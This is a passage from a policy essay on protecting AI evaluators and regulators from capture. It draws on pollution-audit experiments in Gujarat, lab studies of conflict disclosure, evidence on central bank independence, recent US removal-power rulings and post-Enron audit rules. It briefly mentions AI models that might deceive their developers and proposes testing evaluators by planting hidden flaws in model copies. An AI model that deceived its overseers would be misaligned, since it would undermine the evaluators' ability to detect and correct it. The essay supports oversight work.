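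In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a different system that they tested with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these factories a random auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew their readings might be checked. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

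Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
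| All readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors placed nearly three-quarters of their readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The back-checkers found 59% of these readings above the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as above the limit, about a third of all reports of compliance were false under the old rules and about 8% under the new ones.

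Better auditors did not simply move to the better-paid work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself across the two years, they found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules. The firm had the same name, certificate and owners in both cases. An outsider who knew only its reputation could not have told which of its reports to believe. (A stricter comparison, which set each firm's reports against the back-checks, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.)

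The researchers tested the new rules as a bundle, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, back-checks would do little if factories could still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. There is weaker evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Reported pollution in the factories under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began, though something else could have changed at the same time.

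The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives this fall as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator penalised the worst polluters most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity and water in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less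 than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed the behaviour of the factories that risked heavy penalties. An AI advisory panel with no powers and no regulator behind it could therefore change much less, even if its reports were just as honest.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and 3ie, which helped fund the research, notes that the new scheme cited the study. J-PAL's account of the reform includes no measurement of whether audits have stayed accurate since. Duflo and colleagues warned that the gains might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

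### What reputation achieved in the same market

Reputation had some effect under Gujarat's old rules. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same economists measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms whose clients had chosen them. Fifteen reported less pollution than the back-checkers found, but some were close to the truth and the worst was off by one and a half standard deviations. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

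Accurate auditors survived even though most factories wanted low readings. The economists attribute this to cleaner factories, which hired them to show the regulator that they had little to hide. Factories with an auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received 22% fewer costly penalties than those with one at the 25th. Accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, but with only 17 firms, most estimates of their extra pay could be due to chance.

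This is evidence that an auditing firm can benefit from a good reputation, but reputation kept only a few firms accurate, and the average report remained badly misleading. Reputation had this limited effect because the regulator dealt with the same auditors every year and inspected about 80% of the factories itself. Most people who read an AI evaluator's report have no comparable way to learn which evaluators to believe.

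### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Laboratory experiments can separate rules that were tested together in Gujarat. Pensamiento and Valdés, in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, asked whether auditors become lenient because the company pays them or because it chooses them. Players took the roles of firms and auditors. Each auditor saw a batch of plates, some of them damaged, as imperfect evidence about a firm, and then reported the firm as good or bad. In one version the firm chose and paid its auditor. In another it paid an auditor assigned by the computer, and in a third it did neither. An auditor whom a firm picked first had lower costs, so a reputation for leniency was worth money.

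In the first study, 100 players acted as auditors. They gave a good report 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them and 64% when it did neither. In the second study, Pensamiento and Valdés halved the reward for being picked first. The three figures became 69%, 64% and 62%, and these overall differences could be due to chance. But when the evidence suggested that the firm was bad, auditors gave it a good report 42% of the time if it had chosen them and about 20% otherwise. This difference was statistically significant when the evidence against the firm was strongest.

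Choice also affected which auditors got the work. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the better position in 65% of later rounds, while stricter auditors got it in 34% to 42%. A company that chooses its overseer can therefore end up with a lenient one even if no overseer changes her standards.

A false report carried a 5% chance of a 25-token fine, or 1.25 tokens on average, while in the first study a reputation for leniency could be worth about 25 tokens. A purely selfish auditor, one of Hume's knaves, would have passed every firm that could choose her. But many players gave up money to report what they saw, which suggests that selecting conscientious people does some good even under bad rules.

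For AI oversight, the result implies that taking the choice of evaluator away from the company is more urgent than changing who pays.

However, it would be unsafe to conclude that payment is harmless, because the fee in the game was fixed and the firm could not withhold it. An AI company that pays for an evaluation can usually decide whether to pay for another one.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

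Most rules on conflicts of interest leave the conflict in place. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all of them rely on disclosure, which takes little effort and leaves readers to adjust for the conflict themselves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether readers adjust correctly and whether disclosure changes the advice itself.

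The design, which Cain also describes in a doctoral dissertation, used jars of coins worth an average of $18.16. Some of the 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the second incentive.

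| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average exaggeration over the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators who knew of a conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advice they received was almost $8 higher than the advice given to estimators whose advisers had no conflict, but they took off only about $4 more. They were less accurate, and earned less, than estimators who did not know about their advisers' conflict.

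One reason for the weak discount is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer did not significantly change their estimates.

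Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied exaggeration and moral licence further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and again found that disclosure can backfire. Other laboratory experiments have found benefits, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. They also report evidence that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. Feedback alone did not help participants in the coin experiment, who learned the true values in the last three rounds.

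Readers notice disclosures. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised survey of economists and the US public in which a conflict of interest lowered trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average, with large differences between types of conflict. Whether 28% is too much or too little depends on how biased such papers are. Readers of an AI evaluation have the same problem, because they can learn that the company paid for it and still not know how far to adjust the result.

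The coin experiment probably overstates the danger for well-known overseers. Its advisers were anonymous, so exaggeration could not damage their reputations, and nobody could refuse to deal with them. The scientist in the hypothetical case would risk more by exaggerating. Disclosure is also more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an official who can appoint a different evaluator, than to a reader who can only guess how much to discount the evaluation.

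### Bias that people do not notice

The Gujarat auditors who wrote down readings they had never taken presumably knew what they were doing, but Don Moore, Max Bazerman and their colleagues have studied people who believe their own biased conclusions. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this moral seduction, and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. On this view, an accountant knows which conclusion would suit her, and that preference affects how she reads the evidence. She does not weigh the fees from a client against the risk of prison.

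Researchers can test whether such bias is sincere by comparing people's public judgements with those they give when they are rewarded only for accuracy. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that links to an interested party influenced both. Participants remained biased even when they had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they believed their public judgements.

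The other experiments support this less clearly. In the coin experiment, advisers who gained from high guesses also gave higher private estimates, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pensamiento and Valdés looked for the same effect and did not find it. Their auditors were no more likely to believe a firm was good when it had chosen them, and seemed to be returning a favour instead. This may be partly because damaged plates leave little room for interpretation. Somebody deciding whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a minor fault or a warning sign has much more.

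If sincere bias is common among overseers, a record of honesty offers less protection than it seems to. The scientist might never lie and still come to judge the company's models more favorably after two years of friendly meetings. She would pass any test of her sincerity, and the threat of punishment would do little, because she would not think she was doing anything wrong. Rules that prevent such ties, or that bring in a second person without them, do not depend on her noticing the bias.

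### When control backfires

Frey's theory that strict rules can crowd out a sense of duty also has experimental support. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can either impose a small minimum (5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version) or leave the agent free. If agents were purely selfish, the principal should always impose the minimum.

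Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. For example, an agent who would freely have given 30 might give only 10 if that was the minimum, and the principal would lose 40 units. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later work has made this result look less general. When other economists repeated the experiment, their participants answered a questionnaire about control much as the original participants had, but behaved differently in the game. In an extension with 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. People may therefore resent control more in a hypothetical case than when their own money is at stake.

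Another team reproduced the hidden cost but found that it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of related experiments, found that rules imposed from outside, or by one player alone, tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that participants adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. An AI evaluator's staff would probably resent a conflict-of-interest rule less if they had helped write it and it applied to everyone in the profession.

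In an experiment that varied both trust and enforcement, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. They explain in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* that several patterns of behaviour may each be stable, and that people's expectations of one another determine which pattern they settle into. An earlier paper, *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001), found that moderate enforcement can work worse than weak enforcement, which might suggest that people need to trust each other only where the law is weak. If the 2025 finding holds for oversight, appointing people whom others believe to be honest would still be useful under strong rules.

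Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest under back-checks and graded pay, but this is weak evidence against crowding out, because so many of them had been filing false reports that they had little sense of duty left to lose. Staff who joined a nonprofit AI evaluator because they worry about AI are closer to Kosfeld and Falk's generous agent. For them, the safest of the Gujarat reforms are random assignment and central payment, which limit the company's influence without implying that the evaluator is dishonest. Back-checks and accuracy pay are riskier, although back-checks that apply to everyone should cause less offence than those aimed at a suspect.

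### Applying the results to AI evaluators

None of these experiments studied people who evaluate AI. The finding that auditors become lenient when the company chooses them probably applies to them too, because it appeared among both professionals in Gujarat and students in a laboratory, but the remedies are harder to transfer.

Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to assign, all certified to do much the same work. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and random assignment is of little use if only one or two organisations can test for a particular danger. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where auditors have this kind of initial learning to do, though a longer assignment also gives an evaluator more time to grow friendly with the company.

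Access is another difference. A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same pipe or chimney as the auditor. An AI evaluator depends on the company for access, and anyone checking her work would need the same access again. Legal duties do not fully solve this. Gujarat's factories risked closure for not submitting an audit, yet around 30% of those in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the duty applied to them.

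The hardest problem is measurement. The back-checks worked because two teams could measure a pollutant's concentration with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI evaluations could be checked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a standard test on the same version of a model, or confirm from the logs that the first team ran every test it reported, which would catch the kind of skipped work that was common in Gujarat. But no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation nobody has tried. Two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about that, and paying the first for agreeing with the second would reward her for guessing what the second will say.

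Some proposals try to reward accuracy without a back-check. The Institute for Law & AI favours compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on their risk assessments. This resembles accuracy pay, except that errors are corrected only when something goes wrong. For rare disasters, the correction may come far too late, or the loss may be more than the insurer can pay.

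One way to carry out the tests of overseers that Laux wants is to plant flaws for them to find, which would give faster feedback. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by the economist Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. They used back-checks instead because pollution varies on its own. An AI model's flaws do not vary in this way, so a regulator would need the company to train a hidden flaw into a copy of the model. Even then, the evaluators' success rate would only show how well they find the kinds of flaws that people already know how to plant.

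## Central bank independence and changes of governor

Central banks are a useful comparison because inflation rates are published, while nobody can yet count the flaws that an AI evaluator has missed. Dozens of countries have had a central bank for decades, the laws that protect these banks differ widely, and some governments have replaced the governor almost every year. Economists can compare these differences with inflation, but unlike the researchers in Gujarat, they cannot assign laws or governors at random. Governments chose both, often for reasons connected with inflation, and most of the disputes about this evidence arise from this.

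### Independence in law and in practice

Researchers usually measure a central bank's independence by scoring the law that governs it. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the laws of up to 72 countries in each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s on 16 points, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). On dismissal, for example, a law that lets the executive remove the governor unconditionally scores 0, and a law that allows removal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83.

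The index is a weighted average of these points. Rules on the governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other jobs carry 20% of the weight, rules on who makes monetary policy 15%, and the bank's legal objectives another 15%. Limits on lending to the government carry the remaining half, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money.

Central bank laws are incomplete, and governments do not always follow them. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average Argentine governor lasted about 13 months. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. They treated a rate above 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year as a warning sign, since the governor then typically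 leaves sooner than an elected government does. A low rate is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor may also keep the job for a long time.

The table gives both measures for six countries in the 1980s, with inflation converted from the logarithms that Cukierman and colleagues report.

| Country | Legal index | Changes of governor per year | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
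| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.30 | 194% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 318% |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Morocco | 0.14 | 0.20 | 7% |

On paper, Argentina's central bank was more independent than Britain's or Japan's. Across the whole sample, legal independence was almost unrelated to how often governors changed. Industrial and developing countries had nearly the same median score for legal independence, but more than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any industrial country did.

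Cukierman and colleagues tried a third measure, a questionnaire that asked specialists how the central bank worked in practice, including whether it had ever clearly won a dispute with the government. In the 22 countries with enough data, the answers predicted inflation much better than the law did. This may be partly because specialists who know that inflation has been high tend to describe the bank as weak. Still, outsiders could usefully ask a similar question about an AI overseer, such as whether it has ever stopped or delayed something the company wanted to do.

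Newer data still show a gap between central banks' legal independence and their independence in practice. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* describes a general movement towards more legal independence over five decades. But governments that give up legal control may try to regain it through appointments, which economists call the seesaw effect. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, a policy note from a European association of economists, cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s. In an average year, about 10% of them faced political pressure, including some with strong legal protection. Measures of governor turnover can also miss such pressure because, as SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* points out, a governor can stay in office while the government rewrites the bank's mandate or makes resistance harder.

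### Which rules go with low inflation

In the best-known early study, published in 1993, the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This was surprising because in Rogoff's model, a cautious central banker does less to protect output in a slump.

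Cukierman and colleagues studied more countries and found that a central bank's legal independence predicted inflation only in industrial ones. Their estimates imply that moving from Britain's law to West Germany's would go with a fall in inflation from 7% to about 4%. In developing countries, turnover of governors predicted inflation instead. One extra change of governor every five years went with an increase in inflation from, for example, 10% to about 17%.

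The breakdown of the legal index weakens the case for relying on removal protection. The limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in industrial countries. Neither the rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal nor the bank's formal objectives contributed significantly. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, written for the US Congress, also concludes that the results of the early studies seem to be driven by one factor, whether the bank can finance the government.

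Removal protection may still be useful, because countries that are strict on one point are often strict on others, and researchers cannot fully separate the effects statistically. But a narrow prohibition that binds the government may well do more than a general promise to leave the governor alone. An AI equivalent would be a rule that no company may release a model until outside evaluators have had it for a set number of weeks. The rule would restrict the company no matter who ran the evaluation.

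### Doubts about cause and effect

Governors may lose their jobs because inflation is high, in which case turnover would be a result of inflation and not a cause. Cukierman and colleagues tested for this and found that turnover and inflation each predicted the other a decade later. By their estimates, a decade with 100% inflation instead of 10% led to roughly one extra change of governor every four and a half years in the next decade. They concluded that weak central banks and high inflation reinforce each other.

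Later work cast doubt on turnover as a measure of independence. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, found that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high, around elections, and when the political system was unstable. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, turnover no longer predicted differences in inflation between countries. The 2007 working-paper version covers 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, far more than the 1992 study. In *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (2010), the same economists studied governors replaced before their legal term ended, and again found that political and regime instability mattered. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports a weak or non-existent link between independence and inflation, whether independence is measured by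 law or by turnover.

A run of departures from an AI overseer could mislead outsiders in the same way. People may be leaving because the company is pushing them out, because an accident has discredited the overseer, or because the whole company is in turmoil.

The economist Adam Posen raised a deeper objection in the 1990s. Inflation erodes the value of debts, so banks and other lenders have a strong interest in preventing it. Posen argued that where the financial sector is politically effective, it secures both low inflation and an independent central bank. In his view, legal independence reflects the sector's political strength and does little by itself to lower inflation. A country that copied the German law without having lenders and savers like Germany's would see little change in its inflation.

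If Posen is right, an AI overseer's security depends on who would be angry if somebody weakened it. Insurers, large customers and voters might fill the lenders' role, but they would need to notice and care. The law would still matter, because these groups can tell when to object if a statute sets a fixed term for the overseer and states the grounds for dismissal.

The results also depend on which other variables researchers include. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that central bank independence explained little of the variation in inflation across countries once they controlled for economic fundamentals such as openness to trade. Because central bank laws rarely change, these studies mostly compare countries, which differ in many ways that no list of controls will capture. The correlation in industrial countries is therefore poor evidence that passing a law to make a central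 bank more independent would lower inflation.

### Whether it matters who the governor is

Studies of market reactions on a single day avoid some of these problems. A country's political culture barely changes from one day to the next, so if its currency moves sharply when the government names a new governor, the announcement is probably the reason.

Kuttner and Posen (2010), in *Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?*, studied announcements of new governors in 15 countries over 30 years. Exchange rates moved by a statistically significant amount on the news, especially when the choice surprised investors. They moved most where the bank lacked independence or a nominal anchor, such as an inflation target. Investors did not generally treat newcomers as less credible, which suggests that they were reacting to the individual rather than to the change itself.

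*Do Markets Care About Central Bank Governor Changes?* (Moser and Dreher, 2007) covers 44 departures and 21 appointments in 20 emerging markets between 1992 and 2006. On the day a governor's early departure became known, the currency lost 1.4% on average. After scheduled departures it gained 0.2%, though the sample had only nine of these. Across all departures, the extra interest that foreign lenders demanded on government bonds rose by more than 1.5% of its previous level, and share prices fell by about 0.5%.

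The successor's background made no consistent difference. Moser and Dreher checked whether new governors came from inside the bank and whether they had studied in the United States or Britain. They also used a change in the governing party as a sign that the new governor might be more or less tolerant of inflation. These are crude measures of a person, and there were only 21 appointments, so investors may still have cared about who took over. The study does show fairly clearly that investors disliked how some governors left.

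Legal protection also affected the reaction. After an early departure, the currency fell more than 2% in countries whose central banks had above-average legal independence, and about half as much elsewhere. Kuttner and Posen found larger reactions at weaker banks, but they studied news of who the new governor would be, which is most informative where the governor can do as he or she likes. A forced exit is more informative where people had believed the governor was safe. Of the two hypothetical AI panels, the scientist's is like the weak bank and the official's is like the protected one. If a government forced the official out, readers would have to reassess the statute.

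One day's exchange rates reflect only what investors expected. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied what happened after 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They read press coverage of doubtful cases to decide whether the motive was political. For example, they counted India's 2016 change as political. Raghuram Rajan left at the end of a three-year term, but earlier governors had received two-year extensions and he had faced weeks of public attacks. They classified 38% of the changes as political. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies.

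| | Politically motivated change | Routine change |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office of the departing governor | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| New governor has a doctorate | 34% | 60% |
| New governor promoted from within the bank | 30% | 52% |
| New governor belongs to a political party on taking office | 30% | 4% |
| New governor holds unorthodox views on monetary policy | 36% | 12% |

After a political change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, and both inflation and economic growth rose. Professional forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less strongly to inflation. For each extra percentage point of expected inflation, they expected the interest rate to be about 0.73 points higher under a routine appointee but only about 0.5 points higher under a political one.

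The new governor's views still mattered. Expectations of inflation five or more years ahead rose when a politically chosen governor was unorthodox, meaning someone who favoured unusual tools or was willing to help finance the government, but did not change when the governor was orthodox. Choosing an orthodox governor limited the damage but did not undo it, because forecasters expected even orthodox political appointees to be softer on inflation.

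These findings depend on judgement, because Bolhuis and colleagues relied partly on press reports to decide which changes were political and which governors were unorthodox. Hindsight may have biased some of those reports. Political changes were also concentrated in a few countries, four of which made at least three-quarters of their changes for political reasons. However, Romelli's legal index had almost no correlation with how often governments made political changes, and this result does not depend much on borderline cases. The law was therefore a poor predictor of whether a government would interfere.

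A government can also exploit a governor's reputation. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that it has some reason to appoint a person known for independence and then press for looser policy while the public still trusts the bank. In their view, this is how Arthur Burns, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, lost his reputation. An AI company could likewise appoint a respected critic as an overseer and press her for lenient reports. Her first few would help the company more than a long series from someone nobody believed, and its models would be on the market before outsiders stopped trusting her.

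### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

A recent dispute in the United States has tested both legal protection and personal reputation. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 25 August 2025 President Trump told Governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegation, according to PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). She sued, and on 9 September a district court ordered that she stay in her post while the case continued.

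The Federal Reserve also changed its chair in 2026, when Kevin Warsh, a former governor, succeeded Jerome Powell after Powell's four-year term as chair ended. On the day in January when Trump announced the choice, the dollar rose and the price of gold fell sharply. We would expect this if investors had feared a more compliant nominee, because Warsh had a reputation for opposing inflation and people buy gold partly as protection against it. But gold had just risen steeply and may have been due for a fall, so the reaction is only weak evidence of what investors thought of Warsh. The change would not automatically count as routine under the method of Bolhuis and colleagues, because although it came at the end of a term, like Rajan's departure, it followed a long public campaign by the president for lower interest rates.

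On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to remove officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal by the president. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress had relied on that precedent when it created many other agencies. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled 5–4 that the protection of Federal Reserve governors from dismissal is constitutional and that Governor Lisa Cook could remain in office for now.

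The majority treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its history. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the justices compared the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had placed largely beyond political control. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

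The Cook case also shows how much the effect of a removal rule depends on who interprets it. The government argued that "cause" covered any concern the president had about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that no court could review it. Cook argued that it covered only a short list of serious failings. The majority rejected both readings and said cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It left the exact meaning open and decided the case on procedural grounds, because Trump had not given Cook notice and a chance to answer the charge. A written exchange might have met that requirement. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that a president who establishes cause more carefully could still remove a governor.

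Cook kept her vote on interest rates throughout. Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC commissioner in the other case, could not serve during her lawsuit because the Supreme Court had earlier blocked an order that would have let her. The government wanted the same outcome for Cook and argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the end of the case. The same difference matters in an AI overseer's contract. Compensation for wrongful dismissal would protect the overseer, but the company could still launch its model without her. A clause keeping her in post until an arbitrator has ruled would let her oversight continue during the dispute.

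### A US AI regulator with a protected board

After *Slaughter*, Congress will find it very hard to create an AI regulator whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", and a body that investigated AI developers, fined them or blocked releases would do much the same kind of work. The statute could still set seven-year terms for the regulator's members, but the president could dismiss them at any time.

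The Court left open possible exceptions for certain specialised courts and for officers whose functions have traditionally been outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service expects the justices to look for founding-era precedents, which would be hard to find for an AI regulator. A body that only tested models and published the results might argue that it holds no executive power, but it would have to give up the powers that make a regulator effective. Placing AI oversight inside the Federal Reserve would not settle the matter either. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) points out that it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors are protected from removal without cause.

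In the model of the cautious central banker, an appointee whom the government could dismiss at will achieved nothing. In practice, dismissals hurt a government politically, so a respected AI regulator would be somewhat more secure than the appointee in the model. But she would be less secure when an important decision was due. A president who wanted an AI system released before an election, or wanted to overtake a rival country's system, would have the strongest reason to replace her when she was about to object.

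The two rulings do not stop Congress from requiring developers to give evaluators access, or from requiring a regulator to publish its findings by a set date. A publication deadline would at least make interference visible. Congress can also restrict a company's power to dismiss its private auditors, because that involves no presidential power. State constitutions, not the federal rule in *Slaughter*, determine whether a governor can dismiss the head of a state agency, so a state could give its own AI regulator a board protected from dismissal, unless Congress overrode state AI laws.

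### Limits of the comparison

Governments and AI companies face a similar temptation to make exceptions, but leniency is easier to detect in a central bank than in an AI overseer. A central bank has one main target, which other people measure, so if a new governor is too lenient, they can usually see it in prices within a couple of years. An AI overseer may have to judge cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive behaviour in models, and a lenient one can look successful until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders could count how many of its members left early, but could not check whether the departures made its work worse.

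A central bank also acts on its own authority. Its governors can raise interest rates by a vote, whereas most AI overseers have to persuade a company or a ministry to act. The Federal Reserve pays its own expenses, mainly from interest on the securities it holds, while most AI overseers depend on a company, a donor or a legislature for money. Protection from removal matters less for an office with no powers and no budget of its own.

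Financial markets also help protect central bankers. A government that forces out a governor may see its currency fall the same day, and it pays more to borrow if investors stay worried. AI overseers lack this protection because a company that forces one out faces no automatic market penalty. Its share price might even rise if investors expected the next model to reach customers sooner.

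## Conflict-of-interest rules and what the voting records show

Even when the law stops a company or a president from dismissing an overseer, they can still offer her rewards. She may own shares in the company, have a brother who works there, or hope for a job when her term ends. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with ties like these. American auditors and drug advisers have worked under such rules for decades, and the drug advisers vote in public, so researchers can check whether advisers with ties vote differently from those without.

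### What the four tools assume

Disclosure works only if the overseer reports her tie honestly and readers can work out how much to adjust for it, which the estimators in the coin-jar experiment could not do. Its great advantage is that no expertise is lost, because nobody has to recuse themselves.

Recusal helps only if somebody else can make the decision and the overseer's colleagues do not try to please her. In an evaluation organisation with thirty staff, a founder who recuses herself from a report on her former employer will probably still have regular contact with the people writing it, and they may try to please her.

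Divestment means selling the asset that causes the conflict. It works well for listed shares, but shares in a private AI company can be harder to sell. To reduce the burden of divesting, the US government lets officials defer capital gains tax on assets they sell to comply with ethics rules.

Cooling-off periods are based on the assumption that loyalties fade and that a delayed reward is less tempting, but knowledge also fades. An accountant who spends two years away from a client will still understand its accounts, whereas someone who spends two years away from a frontier AI company may no longer know how it trains its models.

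### Auditing after Enron

Financial auditing is the closest established parallel to AI evaluation, because the company under examination pays the examiner. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had one of the best reputations in the profession. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Andersen removed Carl Bass, a partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his role advising on the account in 2001 after Enron complained about him. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

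Andersen's reputation was very valuable to the whole firm, but the partners who handled Enron's account gained more than most from keeping Enron happy. An organisation's reputation restrains its members less when a few of them gain from leniency and all of them share the loss.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, financial systems design and several other services. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave that client's audit after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. The Act also moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. This change probably protects an auditor in Carl Bass's position more than any rule about auditors'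 own ties.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board had to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. A compulsory fee on public companies paid for the inspections. Exactly two of the board's five members had to be current or former certified accountants, so the profession could contribute expertise without holding a majority.

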